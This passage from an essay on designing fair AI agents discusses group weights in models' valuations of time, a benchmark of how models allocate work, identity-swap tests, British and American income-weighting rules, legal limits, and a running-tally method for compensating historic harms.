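The wording of the question also affected the answers. Under one of the three versions, Mistral Large 3 required $25 for every country, the highest amount allowed. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 were more consistent, and differences in average income explained over 80% of the variation in their answers. These two models seem to value time much as an economist would by looking at wages.

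He and colleagues take no position on whether such differences are unfair, since wages and living costs differ between countries. The answer depends on how an agent uses the figures. An assistant that advises someone in Kenya whether to wait an hour for $3 has good reason to consider local wages. But if an airline's agent must delay somebody and chooses whom by minimising total compensation, the prices become group weights. With GLM-5.2's averages, it would delay five Africans for an hour each, at a total of $5.50, rather than one European for an hour, at $6.30.

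Letting a model choose the aggregation rule is also risky. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) had 20 models distribute work among 12 recipients who differed in ability. The fairness score was 1 minus the Gini coefficient, so an even distribution would score 1. The models scored between 0.42 and 0.64, while random assignment scored 0.82. Every model therefore concentrated the work more than chance would, usually to get more output for its cost. Threats or temptations in the instructions could make the distribution more equal.

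The recipients were smaller language models with code names such as AAA, so the experiment can't reveal a bias for or against any group of people. It does show that a designer who tells a model to "allocate fairly" has not specified an allocation rule. None of the four studies covers the most capable models of late 2026, whose valuations may differ.

### Anonymity and need

Anonymity keeps group weights out of the aggregation rule, but not out of the figures that go into it. A sum of squares is anonymous, but if the designer enters A's loss as £10 and B's as £20, the agent still cuts off A.

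The designer therefore also has to describe harm in terms that apply to anyone, such as hours without water, medical need, income or earlier losses. Weights based only on these facts can still favour one neighbourhood, but only because more of its residents are in need, and a southern household in the same position gets the same protection.

Data about need can be biased too. If the agent estimates need from complaints to the water company, it will favour people who have the time and confidence to complain. The designer can compare the estimates with a source that doesn't depend on people coming forward, such as visits to a random sample of households.

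### Tests that swap identities

A tester can look for group weights in an estimator by describing two households with the same losses, recording the scores, then swapping the households' identities and running the estimator again. If the scores change consistently, identity affects them. This test is especially useful for language models, because they have no explicit valuation formula to inspect. The waiting-time study by He and colleagues used this kind of test, changing only the country.

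The score may change because the model infers from the word "Norway" that the user earns a lot, so a change alone doesn't prove that the weight is unjustified. The tester can check this by stating the user's income, the purpose of the appointment and the consequences of missing it. If the difference between countries then disappears, the model was using the country as a guide to those facts, and the designer has to decide whether income should affect the result. A difference that remains is much harder to defend.

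Trhlik and colleagues' results are a reason to run the test inside the real task, with the instructions and documents the agent will use. A model that treats two neighbourhoods equally in a questionnaire may favour one when it drafts a repair schedule.

Swapping names sometimes fails to reveal an unjustified group weight. In an earlier example, an agent preferred to cut off the household with fewer water meters. If the tester swaps the names on the two accounts, the meters stay where they are, so the penalties don't change. To discover that the penalties differ, the tester has to move the loss by cutting off first one household and then the other.

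Even a thorough test covers only the identities someone thought to swap. It also can't detect unfairness from treating different needs as the same.

### Reporting results without weighting them

A designer can calculate how much harm each group bears and report it to people instead of giving it to the agent. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, recommends this for government regulation. He would show the total costs and benefits first, then describe how they fall on different groups, and leave the weighting to decision-makers and the political process. He worries mainly that a single weighted total mixes two questions, whether a policy does more good than harm overall and whether its effects are fairly shared. Readers who see only the total can't tell whether it reflects the policy's overall effect or how that effect is shared.

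This works when a person makes the final decision. A self-driving car that compares trajectories ten times a second can't wait for a person to choose, and its formula will already contain weights. Group reports can still help with such agents if somebody reviews them regularly. For example, a monthly report showing that the north bore 80% of the water cuts would give the company a reason to look for the cause.

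### Trying a range of weights

A designer who cannot avoid using weights can check whether the decision depends on them. HM Treasury asks analysts to calculate "switching values", the values an assumption would have to take to change the conclusion.

Weights based on income show how this works. To allow for the greater value of money to poor households, economists multiply each household's gains and losses by

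(national median income / household's income) raised to a power

The power is an estimate of how quickly the usefulness of money falls as income rises. Suppose A, on half the median income, would pay £8 to avoid a night without water, and B, on the median income, would pay £20.

| Power | Weight on A | A's weighted loss | B's loss | Agent cuts off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weighting) | 1.00 | £8.00 | £20 | A |
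| 1.0 | 2.00 | £16.00 | £20 | A |
| 1.3 | 2.46 | £19.70 | £20 | A |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | £22.63 | £20 | B |

The decision switches at a power of about 1.32, which is well within the range of expert opinion. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* cites values from 1.0 to 1.5 and uses 1.0 to compare costs at different dates, while the Treasury's income weights use 1.3. When the answer depends on such a small difference in the power, the agent could refer the choice to a person or alternate the cuts between A and B.

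If A would pay only £5, even a power of 1.5 would give a weighted loss of about £14, and the decision to cut off A would be the same at every power in the range. The decision could still be wrong, since every row relies on the same data about what people would pay.

### Weights set by a public body

Income weights at least depend on something close to need. When a public body publishes them, somebody is also answerable for the numbers. The Green Book gives the British version:

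weight = (median income of the population / median income of the group)^1.3

Analysts first adjust incomes for household size and make-up. A £1,000 loss to a group on half the median income then counts as £2,462, and the same loss to a group on twice the median counts as £406. HM Treasury requires analysts to show weighted and unweighted results side by side, which meets part of Cordes's objection. The Treasury also suggests testing how uncertainty about a group's income affects the result.

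The formula uses a group's median income, so a rich household in a poor group gets the poor group's weight. An agent with reliable data on each household's income could apply the formula to households instead. The power of 1.3 is also an average. If A would pay £10 and B £20 to avoid equal suffering, as in the earlier example, a power of 1 would make their weighted losses equal, so 1.3 gives A's loss too much weight.

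Applying these weights to a value that is already the same for everyone would be a mistake. The Green Book's value for preventing a death is a national average, so multiplying it by 2.46 would make a death in a poorer group count more than twice as much as the death of someone on the median income.

The United States briefly adopted similar weights. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the Office of Management and Budget, which reviews federal regulations, issued new guidance on 9 November 2023 that applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024. Agencies could weight a group's costs and benefits by the ratio of median income to the group's income, raised to the power of 1.4, which gives a group on half the median income a weight of 2.64. The guidance exempted risks of death from this weighting. The office withdrew the guidance in February 2025, under a new administration,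 and restored the 2003 version, which was still in use when Cordes's article appeared in February 2026.

Cordes, who had reviewed the draft for the office, doubted the basis for the weights. He argued that the belief that money matters less to the rich rests more on what seems reasonable than on evidence. Even if a dollar matters less to one person as their income rises, he argued, it need not matter less to a rich person than to a poorer one. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) presents the opposing case. A weighted dollar is meant to stand for the same amount of wellbeing whoever receives it, which treats people equally. Cordes is right that no measurement can prove that two people get the same benefit from a dollar. But using a total of unweighted dollars to measure wellbeing also requires a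 comparison between people. It assumes that a dollar means as much to a millionaire as to someone who can't pay the water bill, which is harder to believe.

Some details of the weights are still set by convention. Researchers know little about how useful money is at very low and very high incomes, so analysts set thresholds for the range they consider. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth paper calls these thresholds "an arbitrary choice" and argues that analysts should agree on one set so that their results are comparable.

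The American reversal shows that public weights can be challenged and changed. Officials published the weights, critics attacked them, and a new government removed them. A designer who had built the 2023 weights into an agent would then have had to decide whether to remove them too. But public authority doesn't guarantee that everyone affected has a say. The 2003 guidance tells agencies to focus on citizens and residents of the United States and to report effects on other countries separately. Harm to a foreigner living abroad therefore has a weight of zero in the main total, and that person can't vote to change it.

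For language models, Mazeika and colleagues suggest replacing a model's own utilities with those of a citizens' assembly, a randomly selected group that discusses an issue and tries to reach a decision. They simulated an assembly using citizen profiles from US census data and found that this method reduced political bias and carried over to new situations. A real assembly could give the weights a public justification, but a simulated one can't, because no actual citizen has agreed to the weights or can be asked to explain them. American profiles would also be a questionable basis for setting the relative value of lives in Japan and Pakistan.

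### What the law restricts

The law limits how a designer may weight groups. Britain's Equality Act 2010 generally forbids employers, service providers and public bodies to treat people less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. It also requires public bodies to have due regard to advancing equality for groups with those characteristics, a duty the Green Book repeats. Reporting the harm to each group fits that duty well, but giving one race a higher weight would probably break the ban.

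In the United States, courts apply their most demanding test, strict scrutiny, when a government classifies people by race. In 2023 the Supreme Court used it to bar two universities from considering race as such in admissions. German law on automated driving rules out weighing lives by personal characteristics.

Replacing race with neighbourhood doesn't necessarily solve the legal problem. In Britain, a rule that appears neutral can still be indirect discrimination if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without good justification. Data protection law in the European Union and Britain also restricts the use of data on ethnicity, religion and health, which an auditor may need to find out whether an agent harms one group more than others.

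### The case against neutrality

Critics of anonymity point out that equal weights are also weights. This objection is decisive for harm measured in money, because an unweighted sum of what people would pay favours the rich. It is weaker for harm measured as loss of wellbeing. Giving everyone a weight of 1 is still a moral choice, but a designer can defend it to each person without mentioning who they are. Anyone who proposes a weight of 1.5 for the north has to justify it to people in the south. If the reason is that northern households are poorer or sicker, the designer can record poverty and sickness directly.

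Another objection is that anonymity ignores history. Suppose the water company neglected the north for decades because of who lived there. A rule based only on tonight's losses treats A in the north and C in the south as if that had never happened. Some effects of the neglect will persist, such as older pipes, worse health or lower incomes, and a measure that scores levels will reflect them. But even if the north has since caught up, its residents could still say the company owes them something.

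A designer can include such a debt without a permanent group weight by using the running totals described earlier. Suppose the company, after a public inquiry, accepts that A lost 6 units more than C because of its neglect. The agent starts A's tally at 6 and C's at 0. Each night it has to take 2 units from one of them, and it minimises the sum of squared tallies. On the first night, taking 2 from A would add 28 to that sum and taking 2 from C would add 4, so it cuts off C. It does the same on the next two nights, which brings both tallies to 6. After that, the two households take turns.

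If A's squared tally had a weight of 1.5 and there were no opening balance, A would bear about 40% of the losses for as long as the agent ran, regardless of how much the company had owed. The opening balance, by contrast, has a stated size, ends when the agent has worked it off, and applies to households that lost water, whatever group they belong to.

This works only for wrongs that someone can express as an amount of harm, and it makes C bear losses for something the company did. A payment from the company to A would put the cost on the party responsible. It would also work better for insults and exclusion, which nobody can measure in nights without water.
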